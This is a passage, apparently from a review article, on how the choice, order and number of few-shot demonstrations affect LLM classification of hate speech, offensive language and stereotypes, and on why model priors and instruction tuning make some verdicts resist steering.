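A blatant insult may teach a model little, because the model would have called it hateful anyway. A borderline post could teach it more, since the label shows whether the user considers the post hateful. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco tested this on six models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They used five datasets: EDOS (sexism), HS-Brexit and a corpus from the social network Gab (hate speech), and MD and SBIC (offensive language).

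To measure disagreement, they used a program called MACE. It estimates how reliable each annotator is from the pattern of agreement, and then computes the probability *p* that a text's label is positive. The entropy of that estimate is

H = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when the label is certain and 0.693 when the two labels are equally likely. For each label, the ten texts with the highest entropy became the "difficult" demonstrations. "Ambiguous" ones came from a band around the median entropy for that label, and a third group was random. Every few-shot prompt had 20 demonstrations, ten per label, either grouped with all the negative ones first or shuffled.

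These are the mean macro-F1 scores over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Demonstrations | Grouped by label | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.683 | 0.676 |
| Difficult | 0.667 | 0.681 |
| Random | 0.673 | 0.675 |

The zero-shot mean was 0.572, so adding demonstrations raised the average by about 0.10, while the best and worst kinds of demonstration differed by less than 0.02. Ambiguous examples scored highest on EDOS, MD and SBIC, difficult ones on HS-Brexit, and random ones on Gab. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco conclude that choosing examples by entropy helps, but with one shuffle per dataset and such small gaps, the averages do not establish that any of the three methods is better.

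The word "ambiguous" is also misleading. The median entropy was 0.016 on MD, which corresponds to about 99.8% certainty about the label, and even lower on HS-Brexit. On EDOS, it was 0.651, or roughly 65% certainty. These medians cover both labels, and positive texts tended to have higher entropy, so the positive demonstrations were probably less clear-cut than the medians imply. Even so, the "ambiguous" texts were often typical and uncontroversial on four of the datasets and strongly disputed on EDOS, so their slight lead is poor evidence that disputed texts make good demonstrations.

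A few of the published scores also look odd. On HS-Brexit, Llama-3.2-3B scores exactly the same with ambiguous examples as with random ones in both orders, and so does Llama-3-8B in the grouped order. These matches could be a coincidence, since the test has only 168 tweets, or a copying error.

### How much of the gain is format

Part of the jump from zero-shot to few-shot came from answers in the wrong format. Qwen2.5-72B had many zero-shot format failures, which counted as negative verdicts. This sharply lowered its score on SBIC, where more than half the posts are offensive. It scored 0.350, compared with 0.297 for a program that called every post inoffensive. With demonstrations, it scored between 0.771 and 0.801, level with Llama-3-70B. The 20 examples more likely taught the 72-billion-parameter model to answer with a label than to recognise offensive language.

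Averaged over the datasets, Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.20 from demonstrations, and the other five models gained 0.08. Some of that smaller gain may also come from better formatting, because the 3-billion-parameter models, too, failed to follow the answer format fairly often. A fairer baseline would have restricted the zero-shot answers to the two permitted labels, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Where the zero-shot score was already good, demonstrations sometimes lowered it. Without demonstrations, Llama-3-70B scored 0.747 on MD, higher than five of its six few-shot scores. On Gab, its zero-shot score was higher than four of the six. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco write that few-shot prompts did better regardless of the type and order of the examples, but 21 of their 180 comparisons are exceptions, and 11 of those are from Llama-3-70B.

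They also compared prompting with HateBERT, a much smaller model that its developers had trained further on abusive text, and which they fine-tuned on each dataset:

| Dataset | Best zero-shot | Best few-shot | Fine-tuned HateBERT | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDOS | 0.672 | 0.752 | 0.831 | 14,000 |
| HS-Brexit | 0.599 | 0.812 | 0.659 | 784 |
| Gab | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.631 | 22,036 |
| MD | 0.747 | 0.761 | 0.766 | 6,592 |
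| SBIC | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.846 | 35,424 |

HateBERT did clearly better than few-shot prompting on two datasets and clearly worse on two. The few-shot column favours prompting, since each figure is the highest of 36 scores on the test data. On HS-Brexit, the fine-tuned model had only 784 tweets to learn from, so prompting ought to have an advantage there. But selection by disagreement is not well suited to small datasets, because it needs a large pool with several labels per text, and anyone with such a pool could fine-tune a model on it. Gnadt and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off with newer models. Fine-tuning the small Gemma-4 E4B gave 0.741, slightly better than any retrieval method with the much larger Gemma-4 26B.

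### Examples chosen by hand or with a lexicon

People who write their own demonstrations usually pick clear examples of each label. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025) did this in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* for StereoDetect, a dataset whose five labels are stereotype, anti-stereotype (a generalisation that contradicts what society expects of a group), bias, and two kinds of neutral sentence. Their six examples included "Entrepreneurs are ambitious" as a stereotype and "Entrepreneurs have no money" as an anti-stereotype, each with a short reason.

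One study found that the models' answers were highly sensitive to the examples. Most results improved when random examples from the dataset replaced the six hand-picked ones, although the study doesn't report scores for the two sets side by side. This is possibly because tidy examples resemble each other more than they resemble the test sentences. Three of the six were about entrepreneurs, and the stereotype and the anti-stereotype differed mainly in whether the claim was flattering, so a model could have judged sentences by how flattering they were.

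Their published scores do allow a comparison between no examples and six:

| Model | Prompt | Stereotype F1 | Anti-stereotype F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Zero-shot | 0.555 | 0.443 | 0.470 |
| | Six-shot | 0.554 | 0.312 | 0.553 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Zero-shot | 0.254 | 0.015 | 0.285 |
| | Six-shot | 0.207 | 0.260 | 0.402 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | Zero-shot | 0.546 | 0.223 | 0.445 |
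| | Six-shot | 0.568 | 0.268 | 0.521 |

All three models' macro-F1 improved with the examples. But Llama became no better at recognising stereotypes and much worse at recognising anti-stereotypes, so its gain came entirely from the bias and neutral labels. Mistral got worse at recognising stereotypes. Someone who wanted a stereotype detector and looked only at macro-F1 would have missed that the examples barely helped, or even harmed, stereotype detection.

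Local knowledge can also guide the choice of demonstrations. Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2023), in *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*, worked with annotators in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to compile 261 slurs, names of targeted groups and neutral words that often occur in hateful posts. Outsiders would not recognise some of the slurs. In Germany, for example, "Goldstücke" (gold pieces) has become a derogatory term for refugees, and in India "peaceful" can be a slur for Muslims.

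From 128 labelled German or Hindi posts, the researchers first took every post containing a slur or group name from the lexicon, then filled the remaining places at random. They used the selected posts to train a small sentence-embedding model, not as examples in a prompt, so the experiment bears on few-shot learning in general and only indirectly on demonstrations. With 64 posts, using the lexicon raised macro-F1 from 0.51 to 0.54 in German and from 0.47 to 0.50 in Hindi, compared with random selection. With 96, the gains were 0.02 and 0.06. But with 32 German posts, the lexicon set did worse than the random one, at about 0.42 against 0.49.

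All these scores are low, as random guessing on a two-way task gives a macro-F1 of around 0.5 or a little less, and each figure averages only three samples. Still, the lexicon sets usually beat the full 128 posts they came from. Maronikolakis and colleagues think the lexicon filtered out noise. The posts it left out included sarcastic remarks about political parties and a "hateful" post that contained only an account name. The lexicon posts were also easier for a separate classifier to label, with an F1 of 0.61 in German against 0.51 for the full set.

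That is nearly the opposite of the argument for using disputed examples. A disputed post may mark a real boundary between two standards, or it may be a mistake or a joke without its context. Either can have a high entropy score, so the simplest way to tell them apart is to read the candidates before adding them to the prompt.

### The same examples in a different order

In Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco's tests on HS-Brexit, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.771 with random examples grouped by label and 0.675 with the examples shuffled. The published F1 scores make it possible to work out the errors behind these figures:

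| Prompt | Hateful tweets caught, of 18 | Other tweets flagged, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 16 | 48 |
| Random examples, grouped | 17 | 20 |
| Random examples, shuffled | 17 | 35 |

Reordering the demonstrations changed at least 15 of the 168 verdicts, and the difference in score came entirely from false alarms. Recency bias does not explain this difference. It should have led to more false alarms with the grouped prompt, which ended with ten hateful examples in a row, but that prompt produced fewer.

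This result is tentative because Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco tried only one shuffle per dataset, and another might have done as well as the grouped order. The test also has so few hateful tweets that missing one more would lower recall by almost six points. Over all models, datasets and kinds of example, the grouped and shuffled prompts averaged 0.674 and 0.677, so neither order is better in general. The 3-billion-parameter models tended to do better with shuffled examples and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with grouped ones, but one shuffle per dataset is too little evidence to conclude that the better order depends on model size.

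In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) showed that changing only the order of the demonstrations could move a model's results from near the best then available to random guessing. The effect appeared in models of every size they tried and did not depend on a particular set of examples. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another. Good orders can be found by testing them on labelled texts, but a user with only a handful of labels has none to spare. Lu and colleagues therefore had the model generate artificial texts and chose orders based on the entropy of its predictions on them.

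The order of demonstrations matters partly because of how most language models read a prompt. In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) point out that these models process text from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The first demonstration is processed without any information from the others, while the tenth can draw on nine. Moving a demonstration therefore changes the model's internal representation of it, so the new text draws on different representations.

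In one experiment, each test item was presented with ten demonstrations in 20 different orders, and the model's majority answer was recorded. Among the film reviews that Llama-2-13B classified correctly by majority vote, 58.4% got a wrong answer under at least one order. For Flan-T5-XXL, in which every part of the prompt can draw on every other part, the figure was 6.7%. This was a difficult sentiment task with five labels, and verdicts on clear-cut hate speech should flip less often. Accuracy alone can hide this instability, since a model can be right equally often under two orders but about different texts.

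### Whether the set or the order matters more

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the two effects directly. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and arranged each set in the same ten orders, which gave 100 prompts, and tested every prompt on the same 500 items. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the accuracy with set *i* in order *j*, then

- order sensitivity is the standard deviation of *a*ᵢⱼ across the ten orders of one set, averaged over the sets;
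- selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten sets in one order, averaged over the orders.

The tasks were topic classification, multiple-choice questions and mathematics. The models were open ones with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, plus the small commercial model GPT-5-nano. On average, sensitivity to the choice of examples was 2.25 percentage points, 14% higher than sensitivity to their order (1.97 points). In classification alone, the difference was 9%. Larger models were generally less sensitive, with exceptions. GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order (2.34 points) than to the choice of examples (1.98).

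If the scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of two points means that the best and worst of ten orders will typically differ by about six points, which is more than most selection methods gain. The figures for choice and order are close partly because some orders suit some sets and not others, and that interaction counts towards both. Even so, comparing two sets, each in a single order, gives little evidence of which set is better.

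Li and colleagues also searched for good orders. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders on a labelled development set was enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the best order they knew of, and about 250 labelled items were enough for the search. But the best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than a random order on another. They did not test social judgements, which may be more or less sensitive to order.

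Gnadt and colleagues' results suggest a similar limit for judgements about abuse. They varied the order of the labels and the share of positive examples. Putting the criminal tweets last made three of the four models catch more criminal tweets, as expected from recency bias, and raised Qwen3.5's recall from 34% to 63%. Matching the real proportions, about one criminal tweet in eight, raised EuroLLM's macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.66 but halved its recall, from 85% to 43%. In effect, both changes moved the threshold for a positive verdict. Combining real proportions with criminal tweets first looked best for Gemma-4 26B during development, but on the held-out competition data it scored 0.70, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary balanced and shuffled prompt.

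A simpler remedy is to fix the order of labels in advance. *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, 2025) proposes using equal numbers of demonstrations from each class and alternating them, starting each round with the most common class and ending with the rarest. For a hate speech task with four demonstrations, the labels would run "not hateful", "hateful", "not hateful", "hateful". The rare class comes last, where recency bias makes the model more likely to predict it, and the alternation avoids a long run of the same label.

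Szczęsny and colleagues tested three models on four datasets, with ten draws of examples. Compared with a random order of the same balanced examples, alternating the classes raised average F1 from 0.726 to 0.741 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.786 to 0.791 for Mixtral-8x7B and from 0.786 to 0.793 for Llama-3.3-70B. On tweets expressing optimism, the rarest of four emotions in one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.568 with ordinary few-shot prompting. Most of the improvement on this rare class came from balancing the classes, which raised F1 to 0.618, while alternating them as well raised it only to 0.621. The datasets covered logical inference, emotions, sarcasm and word meanings, none of which concerns social groups, but alternation is easy to try and needs no extra resources.

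### Measuring the effect on a new task

Neither good sets of demonstrations nor good orders transfer reliably, so users have to measure the effect of both on their own task. To do this, they need texts that they have labelled by their own standard and kept out of every prompt. A small version of Li and colleagues' design would use five sets of demonstrations in five orders each. Running these 25 prompts on 200 texts produces 5,000 short verdicts, which is cheap with most models. Users can then compare how much scores vary across orders and across sets to see which deserves more attention.

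Scores are not enough, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they nearly did for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ETHOS. A direct measure is the share of verdicts that flip between prompts. If *h* of *n* prompts call a text hateful, the chance that two different prompts disagree about it is

2*h*(*n* − *h*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If 20 of 25 prompts call a text hateful, two different prompts picked at random have a one in three chance of disagreeing about it, and if all 25 agree, the chance is zero. The flip rate is the average of this chance over all texts. It helps to count flips to "hateful" separately from flips to "not hateful", as in the HS-Brexit example, where every extra error was a false alarm. The texts that flip most are also worth reading, since they may show where the user's standard is unclear or the demonstrations fail to express it.

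Any claim that a group's labels steer a model has to be checked against the flip rate. Suppose the flip rate is 10%, meaning that two prompts with the same group's labels, but different examples or a different order, disagree on 10% of tweets. If a prompt with the HS-Brexit target group's labels and one with the control group's labels also disagree on 10%, the labels may have had no effect. To show steering, the two groups' prompts would have to disagree on clearly more than 10% of tweets, and their verdicts would have to differ in the direction of each group's own labels.

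## Why some verdicts resist demonstrations

How many demonstrations it takes to flip a verdict depends on the strength of the model's prior. An idealised calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a post is hateful by the user's standard but not by the one the model usually applies, and the model starts with odds of 19 to 1 on "not hateful", a probability of 95%. Suppose also that each demonstration that contradicts the model's usual standard doubles the odds in the other direction. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds, so after *n* contrary demonstrations they are 19 / 2ⁿ to 1. The table gives the probability of "not hateful" for this model and for one that starts at 3 to 2:

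| Contrary demonstrations | Starting at 19 to 1 | Starting at 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 43% |
| 2 | 83% | 27% |
| 3 | 70% | 16% |
| 4 | 54% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 4% |

At 19 to 1, four demonstrations leave the verdict unchanged and the fifth flips it. At 3 to 2, one is enough.

Only demonstrations that the two standards would label differently count towards the five. The stereotype prompt contains just one, the sentence about women.

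Real in-context learning departs from this calculation. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same result whatever the order of the demonstrations, but in practice the order matters. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested another requirement on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the tests, GPT-4. For example, they showed models a series of coin flips and had them continue it. The flips a model generates contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should not change its predictions. Short continuations mostly passed this test, but longer ones often drifted. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 failed clearly even on short continuations.

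Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, are more favourable to the Bayesian picture. They found that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires, and that most deviations come from badly calibrated priors. Neither team tested anything like hate speech, but if Gupta and colleagues are right, the model's prior is the first thing to check when demonstrations don't change a verdict.

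Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, also found that each additional demonstration adds less evidence than the one before in small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They model the log odds as growing with *N*^(1−α), where *N* is the number of demonstrations and α is a positive number fitted to the model's behaviour. If α were 0.5 (an invented value) and the first demonstration still doubled the odds, the model at 19 to 1 would need 19 contrary demonstrations, instead of the five it would need if every demonstration counted equally. Behaviour therefore changes slowly at first and then flips suddenly, so a user who stops early may wrongly conclude that the verdict is fixed.

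### How many errors a better prompt corrects

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured resistance directly in nine models released between 2023 and early 2025. For each model, they sampled 1,000 texts from each of five datasets: hateful tweets, offensive tweets, toxic chat from online games, hateful comments on Fox News articles, and toxic comments from the Jigsaw forum collection.

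The zero-shot prompt only named the concept, such as "toxic". Other prompts added the dataset's own definition, four random demonstrations balanced between the two labels, or both. Two more came from DSPy, a program that searches 100 labelled examples for the demonstrations that give the highest accuracy. Average accuracy barely moved:

| Prompt | Mean accuracy, nine models |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80.3% |
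| Four random demonstrations | 81.5% |
| Definition | 82.0% |
| Definition and four demonstrations | 81.6% |
| Demonstrations chosen by DSPy | 80.2% |
| DSPy demonstrations and definition | 81.5% |

The automatic search did no better than random choice. It even lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.7% to 72.3%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.5% to 77.5%.

The overall rescue rate was 34.8%, so almost two thirds of the zero-shot errors remained under the new prompts. This figure pools all prompts except the zero-shot one, and at least half of them contained a definition deliberately borrowed from a different dataset. The rescue rate for demonstrations alone could therefore be higher or lower.

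The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with every verdict, and their more confident errors were much harder to correct. Prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors made with a confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90. The odds calculation predicts this pattern if stated confidence roughly tracks the model's actual odds. The 51.8% is less impressive than it looks, because a prompt that merely made an unsure model choose again at random between two labels would also correct about half of its errors.

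The rescue rate fell again at the lowest confidence levels. Many of these texts were fragments of game chat such as "noob" or "bot", with a median length of six words. No definition or demonstration can supply the missing conversation, so a strong prior has little to do with why these verdicts resist demonstrations.

Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to correct:

| Model | Parameters | Zero-shot accuracy | With four demonstrations | Rescue rate, all prompts |
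|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 80.5% | 81.5% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 76.7% | 75.3% | 37.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24 billion | 78.0% | 80.8% | 44.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 81.0% | 82.4% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 79.8% | 81.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 80.5% | 82.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 72 billion | 83.3% | 83.8% | 27.8% |
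| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 81.3% | 82.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | undisclosed | 81.6% | 84.1% | 35.7% |

Each rescue rate covers a different set of errors. Qwen-2.5-72B made the fewest zero-shot errors, and these may have been the hardest. That would lower its rescue rate even if it responded to prompts as readily as the other models.

Repeated correction did not help much either. In a separate test on six of the models, Casanova and colleagues tried to correct up to 100 errors per model and dataset by adding labelled examples, then adding the definition, and finally asking the model to reconsider. The cumulative share of errors corrected rose from 7.5% to 16.3% to 18.7%, but the steps corrected only 8.5% of the errors made with high confidence. The model could see its earlier answers at each step, which may have made it more likely to repeat them. A fresh prompt might therefore work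 better than further correction in the same conversation.

The experiment also used only four demonstrations, two for each label. Perhaps one or two would be relevant to any given text, whereas the idealised model requires five at odds of 19 to 1. In Gnadt and colleagues' tests on German tweets, average scores were still rising between 4 and 32 demonstrations. The experiment is good evidence that a handful of random examples corrects few confident errors, but weak evidence about what 50 well-chosen ones would do.

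### New errors that cancel the corrections

A high rescue rate is not a sign of a good prompt in itself. A prompt that reversed every verdict would rescue 100% of errors, and one that made the model answer at random would rescue about 50%. Both would ruin a classifier that was mostly right to begin with. The missing figure is the corruption rate, the share of right verdicts that the prompt breaks. If *a* is the zero-shot accuracy, *r* the rescue rate and *c* the corruption rate, then

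new accuracy = *a* + *r*(1 − *a*) − *ca*.

If a model judges 803 of 1,000 texts correctly without demonstrations, matching the average zero-shot accuracy, then rescuing 34.8% of its 197 errors adds about 69 correct verdicts, for a total of 872. With four demonstrations, however, the final accuracy is 81.5%, or 815 correct verdicts. The prompt must therefore have made about 57 correct verdicts wrong, a corruption rate of 7%. This calculation is only illustrative, because the rescue rate is an average over all prompts and the final accuracy belongs to one of them.

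The prompt with the dataset's own definition changed 11.3% of verdicts and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. In a two-way task, every changed verdict is either a correction or a new error, so from the published figures we can estimate about 65 corrections and 48 new errors per 1,000 texts. The definition corrected 33% of the verdicts that had been wrong (the rescue rate) and overturned 6% of those that had been right (the corruption rate). As on ETHOS, the change in accuracy was much smaller than the share of verdicts that changed, because most corrections were offset by new errors.

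Right verdicts usually outnumber wrong ones, so a prompt that turns even a small share of right verdicts wrong can cancel out its corrections. At a zero-shot accuracy of 80.3%, a prompt improves accuracy only if it turns right verdicts wrong at less than about a quarter of the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. At 95%, the limit is one nineteenth. Given a definition of hate speech taken from the Twitter dataset, Mistral-Small-24B, the most easily steered model, corrected 73.7% of its wrong verdicts on the other datasets but got 21.0% of its previously right ones wrong. For 1,000 texts with 780 right at first, such rates would mean 162 corrections and 164 new errors.

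Similar rescue rates can also come with very different gains in accuracy. Casanova and colleagues repeated the test on detecting irony and judging whether a sentence is subjective. Demonstrations rescued 45.0% of the errors on these tasks, somewhat more than the 34.8% on toxicity, but average accuracy rose from 65.1% to 78.8%. The models had more errors to correct, and few of their correct verdicts can have become wrong. Demonstrations substantially change these models' judgements on some subjective tasks, so the tiny gains on toxicity don't reflect a general limit of the method.

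### Fit between the model's concept and the dataset's definition

Demonstrations may fail to change a model's verdict because the model already has its own definition of "toxic". To measure how closely that definition matches a dataset's, Casanova and colleagues prompted each model to describe in its own words what content qualifies. They embedded this description and the dataset's definition with six embedding models and averaged the similarity between the two across all six. They call this score definition-specific familiarity.

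The analysis covered 54 pairs of model and dataset, from nine models and six datasets (the original five and another Jigsaw collection). Differences in difficulty between datasets could produce a correlation by themselves, so the analysis used a partial correlation, which removes the differences between datasets. It shows whether the models whose descriptions fit a definition best are also the most accurate on that dataset. The partial correlation was 0.41 zero-shot and 0.62 with four demonstrations. The squares of these figures, 17% and 38%, are the shares of the remaining variation in accuracy associated with the fit.

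By contrast, models that could reproduce more of a dataset's texts from memory were no more accurate on it. All three measures of memorisation had slightly negative partial correlations with accuracy.

The stronger correlation with demonstrations would make sense if demonstrations mainly help a model that already has roughly the right concept, which would be elicitation rather than steering. But the 95% confidence intervals, 0.15 to 0.62 and 0.41 to 0.77, overlap considerably.

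A correlation also cannot show that a better fit causes better verdicts. A generally stronger model might write descriptions closer to official definitions and also classify more accurately, without one causing the other. The calculation removes differences between datasets but not between models, and the 54 pairs come from only nine models. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that a causal claim would require changing a model's concept while holding everything else constant. Still, asking a model to describe the concept takes little effort, and a description that contradicts the user's standard is a useful warning.

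The borrowed definitions are more direct evidence that a prompt can change a model's standard. Narrow definitions, which count only attacks on people's identity, left the share of positive verdicts 7 to 12 percentage points too low. The broadest ones, which count rude or discouraging remarks, left it 9 to 13 points too high. The effect on accuracy could be large. On the Fox News comments, six of the models averaged 78.4% accuracy with the Twitter definition of hate speech and 61.6% with a definition of toxicity in games.

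The Fox News dataset's definition gave an accuracy of 82.6% when applied to the other datasets, compared with 82.0% for matching definitions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first excludes the Fox News comments, which were among the hardest to classify. That exclusion probably accounts for the higher accuracy.

Stated confidence did not indicate that anything was wrong. It averaged 87% zero-shot and between 85% and 91% with definitions, whether or not they matched the dataset. A model can report high confidence that a text meets the definition in its prompt, but it cannot detect that the user supplied the wrong definition. Low confidence can help to find borderline texts, but high confidence does not show that the model is applying the user's standard.

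### Predictions that stay close to the prior

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) used more demonstrations in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, which studied emotions in social media posts. A post could have several labels, such as anger and disgust. The main tests used 5, 15 or 25 demonstrations and five models: GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 2, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B.

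They gave each model demonstrations with random labels, taken from other posts, and used its answers as a stand-in for its prior. Pan and colleagues had used much the same method to measure task recognition. They then gave the model demonstrations with correct labels and compared its new answers with the annotators' labels for the test posts and with its earlier answers. If the demonstrations taught the model the annotators' standard, its answers should move towards the annotators' labels.

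Even with correctly labelled demonstrations, the larger models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B, gave answers closer to those from the random-label prompts than to the annotators' labels, and GPT-3.5 gained essentially nothing from correct labels. On one of the two datasets, the pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 with as many as 85 demonstrations. Only some of the smaller models came closer to the annotators than to their own prior.

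A model's quirks can only partly explain why its two sets of answers resemble each other. They would create some resemblance whatever the demonstrations said, but the smaller models have quirks too. Noise in the labels, which would keep any model from matching them perfectly, doesn't fully explain the language models' poor scores either. A much smaller network trained on the same datasets did far better, scoring more than 50% higher on one of them, so the labels followed a learnable pattern.

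Chochlakis and colleagues also took the answers the model gave when the demonstrations had random labels, used them as the labels in the prompt, and scored the model against them. GPT-3.5's score almost doubled, so it could evidently do the task in the required format.

These findings seem to conflict with Wei and colleagues' result that larger models were better at following inverted labels, but the tasks differ. Inverting two labels is a single rule that every demonstration repeats, while the annotators' use of eleven overlapping emotions follows no rule that a few examples could make obvious. A user's standard for hateful speech probably lies between the two. "Count flattering generalisations too" is close to a simple rule, whereas a moderator's feel for when a joke goes too far is more like labelling emotions. The study identifies a possible cause of resistance but doesn't show how strong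 it is in current classifiers, because all of the models are now old and emotion labels are not verdicts on social groups.

### Labels that a model fails to copy

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an even more extreme test, called label-in-a-haystack, that puts the answer in the prompt. The text to be judged appears with its label among the demonstrations, then again at the end for the model to classify. The instruction describes the ordinary task and does not mention copying, but a model that followed its demonstrations would copy the label every time. Zhao, Fu and colleagues had used a similar test with deliberately wrong labels.

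The team tested GPT and Llama models from 2023 and 2024 on emotions, moral judgements and slurs, with up to 75 demonstrations. On one of the emotion datasets, when the text to be judged was also among the demonstrations, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B copied most but not all of the annotators' labels. They copied much less often when the team replaced that text's label with a random one. Their answers were then closer to the annotators' original label than to the random label, even though only the random label was in the prompt. Smaller models copied more of both the annotators' labels and the random ones.

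When a model fails to copy a label it was shown, the label itself may be bad. To check this, six colleagues of the researchers judged whether labels were reasonable, without knowing what the model had done. They agreed with GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini well beyond chance, and tended to prefer these models' replacement labels to the originals. They did not reliably agree with GPT-3.5 or Llama-3-70B about which labels were unreasonable. All six judges were male student researchers aged 20 to 28, a narrow group for judging whether a reading of somebody's emotions is reasonable.

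The practical benefit was also small. Training a small classifier on the corrected labels raised its F1 from 0.652 to 0.653 on one emotion dataset and from 0.689 to 0.692 on the other, whereas training it on the language model's ordinary few-shot answers lowered its F1 to 0.427 and 0.613. Failure to copy a label is a much more selective signal than disagreement with the model, because including the annotator's label in the prompt makes the model more likely to output it, and the model outputs a different one only when its prior is strongly against the annotator's label.

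The test on slurs is the closest to social judgement. It used a dataset of sentences containing slurs that some LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. Each sentence has two labels for harm, one for when the writer belongs to the group and one for when the writer is an outsider. The researchers labelled the demonstrations from one perspective or the other without telling the model which. The more capable models largely picked up either perspective and, with in-group labels, improved with more demonstrations. So a few examples can convey a standard that depends on an unstated fact about the writer.

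However, the models copied the in-group labels noticeably less often. Chochlakis and colleagues suspect some bias and urge great caution in sensitive settings. Training a model to treat slurs as harmful would make it resist the label that an in-group user wants. The test had only 84 sentences, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a model that rejects a label may be applying somebody else's standard.

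### Instruction tuning and in-context steerability

Some of this resistance appears to come from post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. Post-training includes instruction tuning and usually training on human preferences. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

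"Spectrum Tuning" introduces the term in-context steerability for using examples in the prompt to override a model's prior, as distinct from eliciting a skill it already has. The paper measures this with a collection of more than 90 tasks, including individual annotators' judgements of hate speech, people's survey answers and draws from random distributions.

Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons on these tasks and raised it in 7, with no significant change in nearly all the others. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training aims at. Tuning did not damage the use of demonstrations in general. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, measured by the same procedure, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

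Accuracy understates the effect of instruction tuning. On a survey of human values, Gemma was right about as often after tuning (40.4%) as before (42.1%), but it was far more certain when it was wrong. Sorensen and colleagues also measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual answer. Gemma's average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%.

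In terms of odds, tuning seems to turn many 3-to-2 verdicts into 19-to-1 verdicts. Sorensen and colleagues suggest several explanations, including strong priors, too much training on questions with a single right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks, but their experiments do not distinguish between them. This effect of tuning fits the ETHOS test, in which inverting the labels changed the base Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy far more than the tuned version's.

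Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is a different kind of post-training that starts from the base model:

1. Each training sequence begins with a description of a task, followed by many inputs and outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers, in random order.
2. The model predicts each output from the description and everything before it. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions only, not predictions of the descriptions or inputs.
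3. In a fifth of the sequences, the description is missing, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

For a description *z*, inputs *x* and outputs *y*, training minimises the sum over all the examples of

−log P(*y*ⱼ | *z*, *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁, *y*ⱼ₋₁, *x*ⱼ).

The model has no information about this person at the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers and then shifting that probability in line with earlier answers as they come in. This training rewards weak priors and quick updating, whereas standard post-training often rewards one confident answer.

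The team then tested the models on tasks from sources not used in training. Compared with the base models, Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Accuracy was better in 3, worse in 2 and about the same in 10. The method therefore mostly preserves the base model's steerability and improves its probabilities. This would help a user who wants soft labels more than it would help one who needs a different verdict.

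The Spectrum-Tuned Gemma also followed instructions less well than the ordinary instruction-tuned version, scoring 0.41 against 0.81 on one test. The hate speech judgements were part of the training data, so the tests on new tasks do not show whether the method makes a model easier to steer on social judgements it has not seen. Sorensen and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters. Users of many commercial models cannot choose the base version anyway, because the developer does not release it.

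### When resistance is useful

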